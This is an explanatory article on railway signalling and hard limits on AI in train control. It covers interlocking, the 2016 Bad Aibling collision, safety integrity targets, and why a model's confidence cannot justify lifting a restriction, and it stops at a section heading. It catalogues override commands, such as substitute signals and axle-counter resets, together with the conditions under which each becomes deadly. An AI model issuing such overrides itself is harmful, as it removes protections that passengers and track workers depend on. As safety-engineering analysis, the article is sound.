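# Hard limits on what AI may do in railway control, whatever its confidence

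## How is a railway controlled, and where does AI come in?

Railways now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide which of two trains should go first and to watch the track for intruders, and researchers are training models to drive trains. Some railway commands can kill many people if a single one is wrong, such as clearing a signal into a section of track where another train is standing. Engineers restrict these commands with hard limits, which are rules that bar an action under stated physical conditions, regardless of the model's confidence. Confidence here means the probability or score that a learned model attaches to its own output. The enforcing layer is the equipment or software outside the model that blocks or replaces an action that breaks the rule.

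Much of this enforcing equipment follows principles far older than any learned model. The textbook *Railway Signalling Principles* (Pachl, 2021) traces mechanical interlocking, the ancestor of today's main safeguard, to the late 19th century. Railways need interlocking because of how trains move.

### Why trains need outside protection

Mediarail's *Railway signalling, today and tomorrow* explains that a train cannot go around an obstacle because the rails guide it. The driver can only brake, and trains brake weakly. By Pachl's figures, steel wheels on steel rails have about one eighth of the friction found in road traffic, and so about one eighth of the braking force for a given weight. According to *British Railway Signalling*, a modern express can need more than 2 km to stop on the level and 3 km on a downhill slope. Drivers often cannot see that far, and by the time they see the tail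 of a stationary train, it may be too late to stop. Something other than the driver's eyes therefore has to establish that the line ahead is free and warn the driver well in advance.

The same physics makes trains easy to automate. Their path is fixed and their acceleration and braking are predictable, so Railway Technical's *Automatic Train Control* describes a train as an ideal system for automation. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) dates the first driverless metros to the 1920s. Much of the automation on railways does not use AI.

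### A passing station on a single line

One small station can illustrate most of what can go wrong. It is on a single line, where trains run in both directions on one track, and it has two tracks so that trains can pass each other.

```
                       ___ track 1: train standing ___
                      /                               \
west ---> ---- A --- P1                               P2 --- B ---- east
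     train            \___ track 2: empty ____________/
     approaching
```

Points are movable rails that send a train one way or the other. Points P1, at the west end, lead an arriving train onto track 1 or track 2, and points P2 do the same at the east end. Entry signal A governs trains from the west, entry signal B governs those from the east, and other signals govern departures. One train is standing on track 1, and another is approaching signal A from the west.

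The approaching train can safely enter track 2. If signal A clears while P1 is set for track 1, the approaching train will hit the train standing there. If P1 moves while the approaching train is passing over it, the train may derail. If signal B clears for a third train to enter track 2 at the same moment, the third train and the approaching train will meet head-on.

### The layers of control

Control starts with train detection. A track circuit feeds a current through the two rails of a section to a relay. When a train enters, its axles connect the rails and short the circuit, the relay drops, and the section reads as occupied. A broken wire or a dead power supply also cuts the current to the relay and gives the same reading. Engineers call this design fail-safe because a failure puts the equipment into the state that holds trains back. The alternative to a track circuit is an axle counter,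 which compares the number of axles that have entered a section with the number that have left.

Fail-safe design covers only the failures that its designers anticipated. For example, heavy rust or dirt on the rails can keep a train's axles from making contact, so that an occupied section reads as empty. If heavy rust hid a train on track 1 in this way, every layer above the detector would be working from false information. The usual remedy is an operating rule. A typical one, given by Pachl, requires at least one train to run over each section every day. If none has, the next train must enter on sight, slowly enough to stop short of anything in the way, unless staff can check the section by other means.

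The interlocking is the trackside system that lets a signal clear only when the route is free, its points are locked and no conflicting route is set. If a signaller requests a route from signal A into track 1 while the detector reports a train there, signal A stays at stop however often the signaller repeats the request. If the signaller requests track 2 instead, the interlocking moves P1 if necessary, locks it, checks that track 2 is empty, and clears the signal. P1 then stays locked until the train has passed over it.

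Locking the points does not prevent the head-on collision. A route from A into track 2 depends on P1, and a route from B into track 2 depends on P2, so both sets of points can be in the correct position with two trains heading for each other. Interlockings need a separate function, which Pachl calls opposing locking, to prevent this. The rule against entering an occupied track has an exception for shunting movements, which rearrange vehicles at very low speed.

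A cleared signal gives the train a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a stated point. A red signal cannot stop a train whose driver misses it, so automatic train protection sends movement authorities and speed limits to equipment on board, which supervises the train's speed and applies the brakes before the train can break its limits. The European standard is the European Train Control System (ETCS). In Level 1, transponders on the track pass the data to the train at fixed places. In Level 2, a control centre sends the data continuously by radio, and the driver reads the authority from a display in the cab. Level 2 still relies on track circuits or axle counters to keep trains apart. The changeover is slow. Network Rail's *East Coast digital milestone signals a new era* (2026) announced the first use of in-cab signalling for services on Britain's East Coast Main Line,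 between Welwyn and Hitchin, only this year.

Two further layers keep trains running well. Automatic train operation handles traction, braking and station stops, supervised by automatic train protection. The traffic management system is the control-centre software that determines the order and routes of trains and sends requests to the interlocking to set those routes.

People work alongside these systems. According to *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025), a dispatcher in Germany watches a long corridor or a whole network and decides the order of trains, while a signaller handles the safety-related work in a small, clearly bounded area. The driver obeys the signals or the cab display and, on most lines, is still the only person watching the track ahead.

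Train detection, the interlocking and automatic train protection keep trains safe. Railways rely on traffic management and automatic train operation only for punctuality, because the safety systems block or override their unsafe commands. If the traffic management system picks the wrong train to go first at the example station, the result is a delay. If it requests a route into the occupied track, the interlocking rejects the request. If automatic train operation approaches signal A too fast, automatic train protection brakes the train.

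In normal working, the equipment checks people's actions as it checks the software's, but sometimes safety depends on a person following a procedure. When a fault keeps a signal from clearing, a signaller can authorise a train to pass it at stop, after checks that Pachl sets out case by case. Some control systems also accept override commands that skip some or all of the interlocking's normal checks.

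### How dependable each layer must be

European railway standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Each level corresponds to a band of tolerable hazard rates. A tolerable hazard rate is the highest rate per hour of operation at which the function may fail dangerously. The middle column below lists the bands given in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), and the right-hand column converts them into years of continuous operation.

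| SIL | Tolerable hazard rate, per hour and per function | One dangerous failure in roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |

On the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking and speed supervision are SIL 4 and door control is SIL 3, according to a 2001 study by Peter Wigger cited by Lefebvre Renard and colleagues. They translate SIL 4 as one failure every 100,000 years, which is the strict end of the band. This rate applies to each function separately, so a country with a thousand interlocking functions, all at that strict end, should still expect a dangerous failure about once a century.

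A different scale, the grades of automation, describes how much of the work machines have taken over from staff. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) lists five grades. At grade 0 the driver does everything. At grade 1 automatic train protection supervises a human driver. At grade 2 automatic train operation controls traction and braking while a driver supervises, and at grade 3 the train runs without a driver but with staff on board. Grade 4 automates the remaining work of watching the track, getting passengers on and off, and handling emergencies.

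The grades describe who does each job, and a system can reach a high grade without using machine learning. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* notes that Tang Tao of Beijing Jiaotong University has proposed an alternative scale, which better reflects how much responsibility the vehicle carries.

### What AI does in each layer

Safety depends on how far a model's output can go before something else checks it. An AI system advises if a person has to act on its output before anything happens. It requests if its output goes straight to the interlocking, which can reject it. It acts if its output directly moves a train or a piece of equipment.

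The best-documented AI systems in live railway control are dispatching aids, which advise human dispatchers. DB InfraGO, which manages Germany's rail network, first tried its assistant ADA-PMB on the Berlin S-Bahn, the city's suburban railway, in 2020. By November 2025 it was active in four regions, according to Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers*. Every minute it offers the dispatcher suggestions, such as changing the order of trains or using a different track. The dispatcher accepts or rejects each one and telephones the signaller, who operates the points and signals. DB InfraGO planned to move the suggestions onto the dispatchers' main screens by December 2026 and to replace the telephone calls with digital messages by the end of 2027. In the planned workflow that Zieger and Richta describe, the dispatcher and then the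 signaller can still reject a suggestion.

Machine learning plays a small part in ADA-PMB. The system builds a mathematical model of the traffic, with safe operation among the constraints, and gives a conventional optimiser 60 seconds to minimise the total delay. It discards any plan that might be more than 10% worse than the best possible one. For trains where the previous solution is of no use, machine learning supplies hints about likely speed profiles, which give the optimiser a starting point for its search. The optimiser can override a bad hint, but doing so takes computing time. In slides from September 2025, Richta put the performance gain from these hints at up to about 10%. Her team also tested a model that predicted whether two trains should swap places, but left it out because it brought no significant gain.

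The reason Zieger and Richta give for keeping machine learning in this minor role is DB InfraGO's duty to treat all train companies equally, not safety. It is hard to explain why a learned model preferred one company's train to another's, or to prove that its answer was the best available.

Richta also told Railway Gazette International that hard-wired protocols in the signalling centres prevent dispatchers and signallers from ever authorising an unsafe movement. This is a fair account of normal working, but it is too strong as a general statement because of the fault procedures described above. The protection matters most on lines such as parts of the Munich–Lindau route, where the signaller is also the dispatcher and nobody else can question a bad suggestion.

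Another Deutsche Bahn tool handles the kind of choice that arises around the example station. When two trains reach a single-track section together, it calculates which should go first, and dispatchers can simulate the consequences on screen before they decide. According to Deutsche Bahn's *Artificial intelligence at DB*, the tool has made up delays of up to eight minutes in Stuttgart, and the company is also introducing it in the Munich and Rhine-Main networks.

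Timetable generation is less directly tied to train movements, since people can check a timetable long before any train runs to it. Britain is at the trial stage. In April 2026, GBRX, the strategic technology body for Britain's railway, launched a set of AI "pathfinder" projects. Rail Engineer's *GBRX launches its rail industry AI plan* lists network planning and network operations among them. The British regulator's *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (Office of Rail and Road, 2026) also includes automated timetable generation and treats the projects as a way to identify barriers to adoption. ComNews' *ИИ выходит на пути* (2026) reported a Russian plan to fit 20 stations with "elements of artificial intelligence" over the next few years, with a pilot at Chelyabinsk-Glavny nearly complete. That phrase could cover anything from a camera to a route planner, so it is unclear whether the systems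 will advise, request or act.

Automatic route setting has long sent requests to interlockings without a person in between, and it does not need a learned model. Neither of the German aids can send requests this way. If an AI system could, the interlocking would reject its request at signal A just as it rejects a signaller's.

Camera surveillance is used on a far larger scale, and it advises by raising alarms. 安 (2026), in *人工智能+铁路应用场景，国家铁路局有新动作*, reported figures that Liu Yan of China's National Railway Administration gave in August 2026. About 56,000 cameras along the high-speed lines feed a system that combines video and radar to recognise people and objects on the track, and by April 2026 staff had dealt with nearly 310,000 valid alarms. That figure leaves out false alarms and missed intruders, so it does not show how reliable the system is. In China, AI also checks whether track workers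 have left their permitted area or taken off their helmets.

In the layers responsible for safety, AI mostly helps with maintenance. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite neural networks that predict when track circuits and the motors that move points will need maintenance. Their employer, Alstom, builds trains and signalling and would gain from wider use of AI, but they report that railways currently use it only where safety does not depend on it.

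Learned driving systems would control the train directly, but they remain largely a research subject. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* describes fully learned perception for automatic train operation as niche, and attributes this partly to European standards, which offer learned components no concrete route to approval. *On Some Aspects of Distributed Control Logic in Intelligent Railways* (2026) surveys work on reinforcement learning, a method in which a model improves by trial and error. One project trains a model to control the speed of urban trains so that the current collector on the roof vibrates less. Another uses reinforcement learning to reschedule high-speed trains in emergencies.

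Obstacle detection is where safety comes closest to depending directly on AI. Without a driver looking ahead, some other system has to detect a tree or a person on the line. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026) lists the detection of collisions, and of objects the train has run over, among the open problems of highly automated main-line running. A detector that triggered the brakes would need its own safety grade. For driverless freight trains, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) proposes that the detector may miss an obstacle no more than 10⁻⁷ times per hour, or about once in 1,100 years of running, and predicts that official requirements will be no stricter than SIL 3. That target is looser than the interlocking's, but the interlocking could not make up for a miss. Track circuits and axle counters detect rail vehicles, so signal A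 could still clear with a fallen tree on track 2.

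## Which actions must an AI never be able to take?

An AI may add a restriction but may never remove one by itself, because a wrong permissive action can do much more harm than a wrong restrictive one. A restrictive action stops or slows a train or adds a protection, while a permissive action lets a train move, go faster or enter a place, or removes a protection. Suppose a learned detector watches for fallen trees on track 2 at the example station through a camera. If its output can hold signal A at stop, a false alarm delays the approaching train by a few minutes. If its output can also clear signal A, a missed tree can derail the train.

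The limit covers only what an AI does "by itself", so it can still do useful work. A traffic management system may still request routes, because the interlocking can reject them. The detector may report that the tree has gone, but a person or a separate safety system has to approve lifting the hold, because lifting it is permissive even though the detector imposed it.

The rule fits the tree well but fits points badly, because moving points neither stops a train nor lets one go. Suppose the approaching train has already passed signal A on a route wrongly set for the occupied track 1, and a model orders P1 to move so that the train runs into track 2 instead. The order is meant to prevent a collision, but points take several seconds to move, and a train that reaches them halfway through will probably derail. Whether the order is safe therefore depends on where the train is. Even stopping can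 be the wrong choice, for instance when a train is on fire in a tunnel. Besides the rule, railways therefore need a list of particular actions and the physical condition that makes each one deadly. Hazard analysis is the method for compiling that list.

### Actions that the normal checks cover

Clearing a signal or extending a movement authority can cause a fatal collision when another train stands in the route or has authority to enter it from the other end. The interlocking prevents both actions in these cases, as long as train detection is correct. ORR's *Command, controlling and signalling*, a strategy chapter from the British rail regulator, says accidents caused by signalling faults are rare but potentially catastrophic. It calls for thorough investigation of every wrong-side failure, which is a fault that removes protection instead of adding it.

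Points are deadly to move when a train is on them or too close to stop, which is why the interlocking locks them.

A signaller who changes plans may put a cleared signal back to stop, which is restrictive. Releasing the route beyond the signal is permissive, because it unlocks the points and allows a conflicting route while a train that saw the clear signal may still be running in. Interlockings therefore hold the route until the train has passed or has had time to stop. Some of this protection can depend on staff. *Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung, 2018), the official German investigation of a head-on collision in Bavaria, gives an example from Kolbermoor, an unstaffed station on that line. Signals there keep a stretch of track free beyond the stopping point in case a train overruns. Before releasing that stretch by command, the signaller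 has to hear from the driver that the train has stopped.

An AI must never be able to drive a train above its supervised speed, which can be deadly when a curve, a set of points or the end of the movement authority lies ahead. Automatic train protection brakes the train if it exceeds that speed, whether a person or an AI is driving.

Opening a level crossing can be deadly when an approaching train can no longer stop before it. At the Kolbermoor crossing, the signals on either side clear only once the crossing is secured, and axle counters trigger its reopening after the train has passed. Protection is weaker where no signal depends on the crossing being secured.

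Safety data is harder to protect. If someone deletes a temporary 30 km/h limit for a damaged bridge, or attaches it to the wrong kilometre, train protection will supervise every train there at the normal line speed, because neither it nor the interlocking can check the bridge itself. The safeguard is a second person who compares the entry with the original order. Errors in such data can last for years. In February 2016 the German bulletin of temporary speed restrictions still listed gaps in radio coverage around Kolbermoor, although a transmitter installed in 2010 had closed them. That error was on the safe side, but the equipment would not have caught a dangerous one.

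### Override commands

When fail-safe equipment breaks down, it can hold a signal at stop for as long as the fault lasts. Trains still have to move, so railways give their staff override commands. Staff use these commands in ordinary operation. Signallers at Bad Aibling, for example, used one of them 12 times between 12 November 2015 and 9 February 2016, about once a week.

An AI needs a stricter limit on override commands than on the rest of the catalogue. Override commands take effect with no further check, so the AI should have no means of issuing them.

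The most direct override authorises a train to pass a signal at stop. In Germany a signaller can do this with a substitute signal, a set of extra lights on the mast of the main signal. Pachl (2018), in *Das Ersatzsignal*, describes it as a way to authorise a train while bypassing every technical safety function, although at Bad Aibling two technical conditions still applied. For the station's exit signal, the circuit that moves the points had to be blocked, and for the next signal along the line, a train had to be standing in the section before it. Neither condition depended on whether a train was coming the other way.

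ETCS imposes a speed limit in the same situation. Under DB InfraGO's operating rules, a driver with special authority to pass a signal at stop activates an override function in the cab. The on-board equipment then holds the train to 40 km/h, and the driver must run on sight.

Resetting an axle counter is less visible than lighting a substitute signal and may do more damage. A wrongly lit substitute signal endangers one train, but a wrong reset leaves the interlocking working from false data for every train that follows. A counter that has missed an axle keeps showing its section as occupied after the train has left, and a reset returns the count to zero. If a wagon is still in the section, the interlocking will treat the track as free and clear an ordinary signal into it. In one safer design, the section stays marked as occupied after a reset until a first train has run through on sight and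 the counter has counted as many axles out as in.

Forcing a route release frees locked points when the normal release has failed, for example because a section still reads as occupied after the train has cleared it. It becomes deadly if the train is still on the route or approaching it.

Track workers depend on a block that the signaller places on the line. Train detection does not register the workers, so once the signaller lifts the block, the interlocking can clear a signal towards them with all its conditions met. Only someone at the site can know that everyone, with their tools and machines, is off the track.

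Isolating train protection removes its supervision of both speed and stop signals. A French high-speed train derailed at Eckwersheim during an overspeed test run with its train protection isolated. According to a comment in Railway Gazette, French investigators drew attention to the isolation and asked whether the trial procedures had cut the safety margins too far.

A driver can also override train protection while it is switched on and working. *Zugkollision, 14.02.2022, Bf Ebenhausen-Schäftlarn* (2025), an interim German investigation report, describes a train that passed an exit signal at stop. Train protection stopped the train, but the driver released the brake, waited briefly and drove on towards a single-track section without calling the signaller. Another train was approaching from the far end, and the two collided.

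Re-energising the traction current can kill anyone who is touching the overhead line or working close to it. The 2016 collision at Bad Aibling damaged a 15,000-volt overhead line, and about 750 rescuers and helpers came to the scene. An electrical control system can detect that a short circuit has cleared, but not whether anyone is standing next to the wire.

### How railways guard these commands for human staff

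Railways put several obstacles between a signaller and an override. The first is that an override takes a separate, deliberate action. On the Bad Aibling control desk, the signaller had to use a substitute signal by pressing the signal's own button and a group button in a red block elsewhere on the desk at the same time, so a slip of the finger could not trigger it. The second is a counter that advances with each use. The signaller has to log the time and the train beside the new reading, and a supervisor can later ask for an explanation.

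The third obstacle is a written procedure. Before lighting a substitute signal on an open line, a German signaller must establish that the last train has left the section complete. This means confirming that the train has passed the checking point and carried its tail marker, and that the signal behind it is at stop. Finally, a second person is usually involved. Where different signallers control the two ends of a section, the one at the far end confirms the train's arrival and places a reminder and a lock on the controls for the opposite direction.

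These guards slow people down, leave a record and give people a chance to notice a mistake, but none of them measures the physical condition that makes the command deadly. Most of them would do little to prevent a mistake by software, because a program can send two commands as easily as one and a counter will not slow it down.

A safeguard that depends on a second person can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. The signaller at Bad Aibling controlled both ends of the section towards Kolbermoor, but the rules assumed a colleague at the other end, so he would have had to exchange the safety messages with himself.

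### Bad Aibling, 9 February 2016

A single track about 5 km long connects Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor. An eastbound train from Munich and a westbound train from Rosenheim were due to pass at Kolbermoor, where the westbound train would wait until 06:45. The eastbound train was running about four minutes late, which was not enough to change where they would pass.

The signaller wrongly believed the trains were to pass at Bad Aibling. By 06:38:35 at the latest, he had set a route for the westbound train out of Kolbermoor onto the single track, and the exit signal there was showing clear by 06:39:52. He then realised the trains were to pass at Kolbermoor and changed the eastbound train's track at Bad Aibling, using counted override commands to release a route and switch off a level crossing. He did not cancel the westbound train's route out of Kolbermoor, and the Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung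 thinks he had probably forgotten setting it.

When the signaller tried to clear the exit signal at Bad Aibling for the eastbound train, the interlocking kept the signal at stop because the westbound train already had authority to enter the same track. Investigators later tested this protection and found that it worked in both directions.

The signaller mistook the refusal for a fault. An indicator on the control desk showed that the two intermediate signals on the line were locked, but they always locked as a pair, so he could not tell from it which direction was in use. The track display for the open line stayed dark. A 1984 federal railway instruction had called for direction controls with indicators on lines of this kind, but existing installations needed them only as funds allowed, and Bad Aibling had never received them.

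He next tried to clear the supposed fault with a counted command that releases the locking of the line. He pressed it together with the button for the eastbound intermediate signal, and nothing happened. If he had used the button for the westbound signal, the locking would have released and the exit signal at Kolbermoor would have changed to stop while the westbound train was still at the platform.

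At about 06:43 he lit the substitute signal at the Bad Aibling exit, and the eastbound train left at 06:43:38. At about 06:45 he lit a second one at the intermediate signal, just beyond the next halt. Instead of making the required check that the line was clear, he had used a quicker test on the control desk, which the rules prohibited while the line was locked. He had also not given the driver the order to run on sight that the rules required after the failed release. The first section ahead of the train was empty, but the authority given to the oncoming train barred the movement. The operating rulebook mentioned this condition only in its list of definitions.

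The signaller was expecting a call from the westbound driver, because drivers waiting to pass another train usually called. But this driver had a clear signal and no reason to call. The train left Kolbermoor on time at 06:45:02.

After realising his mistake, the signaller made an emergency call at 06:46:20. The radio panel had one key for calling trains and another for calling staff along the line, and he pressed the second, so neither driver heard him. The trains collided 36 seconds later. He made a second call after the collision, again to the wrong group. The investigators concluded that a correctly addressed first call could have prevented the collision.

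According to the report, 11 people were killed, 27 seriously injured and 63 slightly injured, and one of the seriously injured died two months later. The report found no error by the drivers, and train protection was working on both trains.

### Distraction, rules and equipment

The signaller had played a game on his phone for almost 22 of the 31 minutes up to 06:40:47. He had stopped before he lit either substitute signal, but an analysis by the Technical University of Braunschweig concluded that the game had contributed directly to his confusion about the passing place. The criminal trial concentrated on the phone. Pachl (2019), in *Sicherheitsempfehlungen der BEU nach dem Unfall von Bad Aibling*, accepts that the signaller was distracted but argues that this cannot explain why every other barrier failed. *Bad Signaling at Bad Aibling* (2016), a hobbyist's blog post, likewise argues, more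 bluntly, that signalling exists so that a distracted operator does not cause an accident. The investigators also blamed incomplete indications, rules that were difficult to apply and poor local instructions.

When a signal will not clear, Swiss rules require the signaller to assume first that someone has left out an operation or that traffic is preventing the signal from clearing. The signaller may treat the equipment as faulty only after ruling out both. German rules told signallers what to do about a fault but not how to establish that there was one. According to Pachl, the German infrastructure manager adopted the Swiss rule word for word in the summer of 2018. An AI that handles faults would need the same presumption, because the interlocking's failure to clear a signal is evidence about where the trains are.

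The investigators also questioned the substitute signal. Since 1943 German signallers had generally been able to light it without any technical condition, and only Germany and Austria allowed this without requiring trains to run on sight or slow down noticeably. The investigators suggested that the equipment could block the substitute signal whenever a train has authority to leave from the opposite end. Railway Gazette worried that protecting the substitute signals would lead to ever-increasing complexity and cost. It also doubted that a speed restriction would have made the Bad Aibling impact much less severe, because the other train was running at full speed. This doubt supports the technical block, because running on sight protects much less well against an oncoming train than against a standing one.

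A near miss eight years later showed the value of the restriction when a train is standing on the line ahead. *Trouble due to operational error Bruchköbel station* (2025), a report by the same investigation body, describes the incident, which began with a detection fault at neighbouring Nidderau station on 10 February 2024. The equipment failed safe and two signals returned to stop. The train-number display moved a number forward whenever a signal returned to stop, so it showed a freight train inside Nidderau station while the train was still standing on the line outside. The Nidderau signaller believed the display and told his colleague at Bruchköbel that the train had left the section, although he had not seen it pass. The colleague then used a substitute signal to send a high-speed passenger train into the occupied section.

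Two people were involved, but the second only passed on the display's error. A model given the same train numbers would have started from the same false position. According to the investigators, a collision was prevented by a written order to run on sight, which the railway had made compulsory in such cases after Bad Aibling. The Nidderau signaller also noticed his mistake and sent an emergency stop, and the passenger train halted in time.

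The fault that began this sequence failed safe, but within ten minutes it had led to an override. False restrictions therefore carry some danger, because staff have to work around them. Even an AI that may freely add restrictions needs to be right most of the time, or it will push staff towards using the commands with the fewest checks.

An AI may request the first five actions in the table wherever a safety system can reject the request. It should not be able to take the other seven.

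| Action | Deadly when | Existing guard |
|---|---|---|
| Clear a signal or extend a movement authority | Another train is in the route or has authority to enter it | Interlocking |
| Move points | A train is on them or too close to stop | Interlocking |
| Release a route | A train is approaching and may not stop | Interlocking holds the route; in some cases the driver confirms the stop |
| Exceed the supervised speed | A curve, points or the end of the authority lies ahead | Automatic train protection |
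| Open a level crossing | The train cannot stop short of it | Interlocking, where signals depend on the crossing |
| Change safety data | The new value is higher than the track allows | A second person's check; no automatic guard |
| Authorise a train past a stop signal | The line ahead is occupied or an opposing train has authority | Two buttons, counter, clearance check, running on sight; 40 km/h limit under ETCS |
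| Reset an axle counter | A vehicle is still in the section | Clearance check; in some designs, a first train on sight |
| Force a route release | A train is on the route or approaching | Counter and written procedure |
| Lift the protection of track workers | People or machines are still on the track | Confirmation from the person in charge at the site |
| Isolate train protection | The train runs on at normal speed | Written procedure |
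| Re-energise the traction current | Someone is at or near the overhead line | Confirmation from everyone in charge of work on the line |

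## Why can high confidence not unlock a barred action?

Suppose a wagon has left track 2 at the example station, the axle counter still shows the track as occupied, and a model watching through a camera is 99.9% confident that the track is empty. A hard limit would still bar the model from resetting the counter, even though a reset would save staff a walk to the track. The case for the limit rests on how often such a model would be wrong, whether anyone could prove a lower error rate, and where the 99.9% comes from.

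### How often a 99.9% confident model is wrong

Assume first that the model's confidence figure is exactly right, so that when it outputs 99.9%, it is wrong once in 1,000 cases. One station might go for years without an error, but a network whose models make 10,000 such decisions a day would average ten errors a day.

Hazard analysis sets a target of SIL 4 for functions such as the interlocking, and the strict end of that band allows one dangerous failure in a billion hours. To meet that limit, a model that makes one decision a minute could make only one dangerous error in 60 billion decisions, which corresponds to a confidence of about 99.999999998%. At 99.9%, it would make an error about every 17 hours. According to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, the typical accuracy target for AI models is 80 to 99%.

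Converting between errors per decision and errors per hour is easy to get wrong. In *Missing the Mark?*, a paper on safety targets for AI in railways, Gabler and Hiremath imagine a train protection system that reads trackside marker boards by camera. The system is allowed to miss a board no more than 0.001% of the time in any third of a second. They equate this with 9.26 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour, which would satisfy SIL 4. But they divided by the number of such intervals in an hour, 10,800, when they should have multiplied. The correct result is about 0.11 failures per hour, or about one miss in every nine hours of reading boards.

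Many errors do no harm, which weakens the argument a little. If only one wrong decision in 1,000 coincided with a real danger, the model in the one-a-minute example would still exceed the target 60,000 times over. A model that took one decision a day could make at most 2.4 dangerous errors per 100 million decisions and still meet the target, which is also far stricter than 99.9%. The arithmetic does not rule out a model that outputs 99.999999998%, but someone would have to show that this figure is true.

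### What it takes to prove a failure rate

The direct way to prove a low failure rate is to run the equipment and wait. If a unit fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). That chance falls to 5% when λT reaches about 3, so engineers need about 3/λ hours without a failure to rule out a rate of λ or higher with 95% statistical confidence. This confidence describes the strength of the test evidence and is unrelated to the model's own score. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the test would take 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years for one unit. A thousand identical units would need 342 years, without one dangerous failure or any software update that changed their behaviour.

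*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) gives 300 million failure-free hours for SIL 4, which matches the looser end of the band, and 3 million for SIL 1. Braband, of the signalling manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the certification company TÜV Rheinland, report that even these totals are hard to accumulate. But a thousand units could reach 3 million hours in about four months, so the waiting-time argument is weak at SIL 1, though very strong at SIL 4.

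Braband and Schäbe (2022) explain in *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications* that if a model makes no errors in n test cases, its error probability is below 3/n at 95% statistical confidence. The test cases have to represent everything the model will meet in service. Reusing the same recordings increases n but adds little knowledge. Recombining parts of recordings can create new cases. A simulator can also create them, and faster than real running, but then the proof is only as good as the simulator. Braband and Schäbe consider testing practical for low safety grades and expect higher ones to need a proof by analysis.

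Engineers establish an interlocking's failure rate by analysis, not by running it for 3 billion hours before putting it into service. They break a hazard down into the component failures that could cause it and take the rate of each from reliability handbooks. For the software, they rely on a strict development process, in which people can read the program and trace every part of it to a requirement.

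This second route is largely closed to learned models. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, explain that a model's behaviour depends mostly on many parameters set in training, which nobody can trace to individual requirements. Testers of ordinary software also check that their tests run every part of the code. In a learned model, a single random input may run most of the code, so passing this check means little.

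The proof argument therefore depends on the methods available today. A better theory of learned models could weaken it, especially for sensor data whose physics engineers understand well. Braband and Schäbe's 2020 paper considers giving a model part of the permitted failure budget, but it also offers a simpler solution, in which a conventional system with the necessary SIL acts as an enforcing layer, checking every dangerous decision and blocking the bad ones.

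### The Siemens student contest

The same paper ended with a challenge to other researchers. They were to train a classifier on a set of points on a plane, each belonging to one of two classes, and produce a safety argument for it that would meet an existing standard. Siemens Mobility turned the challenge into a student contest, which ran from February to July 2021.

Each point had two coordinates and a colour, red for a signal at stop or green for clear. Calling a red point green was the dangerous error, because a train would then pass a signal at stop, while the opposite error only caused a delay. The organisers removed most of the difficulties of real railway data. Every label was correct, the points were independent of each other, their distribution never changed, and a boundary could separate the two colours perfectly. The target was also mild, at no more than one dangerous error in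 1,000.

Teams from 18 universities in 15 countries submitted 32 entries, using methods that ranged from classical statistics to neural networks. No team, including the winners, produced a theoretical argument that met the target. The organisers then tested the classifiers on new points, and more than half performed worse than their teams had estimated. A few teams met the target in practice or came very close, but some of these did so by labelling an unacceptable number of green points red.

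The contest is five years old and the entrants were students, so its results are weak evidence of how well a current model could draw the boundary. Some teams also made their task harder than necessary by ignoring the guarantee that the colours were separable, or by choosing a statistical confidence well above 95%. The small data sets were a more basic obstacle. Even if a team had kept all 1,000 points in the smallest set for testing and made no errors, it could have concluded from the 3/n rule only that the error rate was below 3 in 1,000.

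The teams' theoretical estimates all had roughly this form:

p ≤ R + c · √((S + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here p is the true error probability and R is the error rate measured in validation. S grows with the model's complexity, n is the number of examples, 1 − δ is the chosen statistical confidence, and c is a constant that depends on the estimate. The bound can never be lower than R. Even when R is zero, the second term remains, and it shrinks only with the square root of n. Making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many examples. Reducing it from one in 1,000 to 1.7 in 100 billion would take about 3.6 million billion times as many.

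The 3/n rule is less demanding, since ten times as many test cases give a bound ten times lower. But it applies only when a finished model makes no errors on fresh test data. A more capable model can reduce R, but it cannot remove the need for examples. Extra assumptions about how the data arises can reduce that need, but somebody then has to justify them for a real railway.

### Where the confidence comes from

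A model's confidence works badly as a safeguard because the same model produces both the confidence and the answer. Trusting a model more when its confidence is high works to some extent in ordinary use, for instance when a dispatching aid ranks its suggestions.

A typical classifier gives each possible answer a raw score, then rescales the scores so that they add up to one. The highest rescaled score is the model's confidence. This calculation includes no independent check of the track. If snow covers the camera lens and the model mistakes the white image for an empty track, the same misreading can produce both the wrong answer and the high score. If rust prevents a track circuit from detecting a train, a model that relies on the circuit's output can be very confident that the section is empty.

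#### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be correct in 90% of the cases where it outputs 90%. Testers sort the cases into bands by confidence and compare each band's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The average gap is called the expected calibration error. Engineers can often make this gap small for inputs similar to the test data by fitting a simple correction to that data.

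Good calibration is measured across many cases and does not guarantee that any particular prediction is right. A model that is fixed after training also repeats its mistakes. Braband and Schäbe point out that an error found in validation will recur whenever the model receives the same data, and probably when it receives similar data. Suppose low winter sun hides a wagon from the camera at the example station at 08:10. The model may be right 99.9% of the time across the network and still be wrong at this station on every clear morning in January.

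#### Unfamiliar inputs

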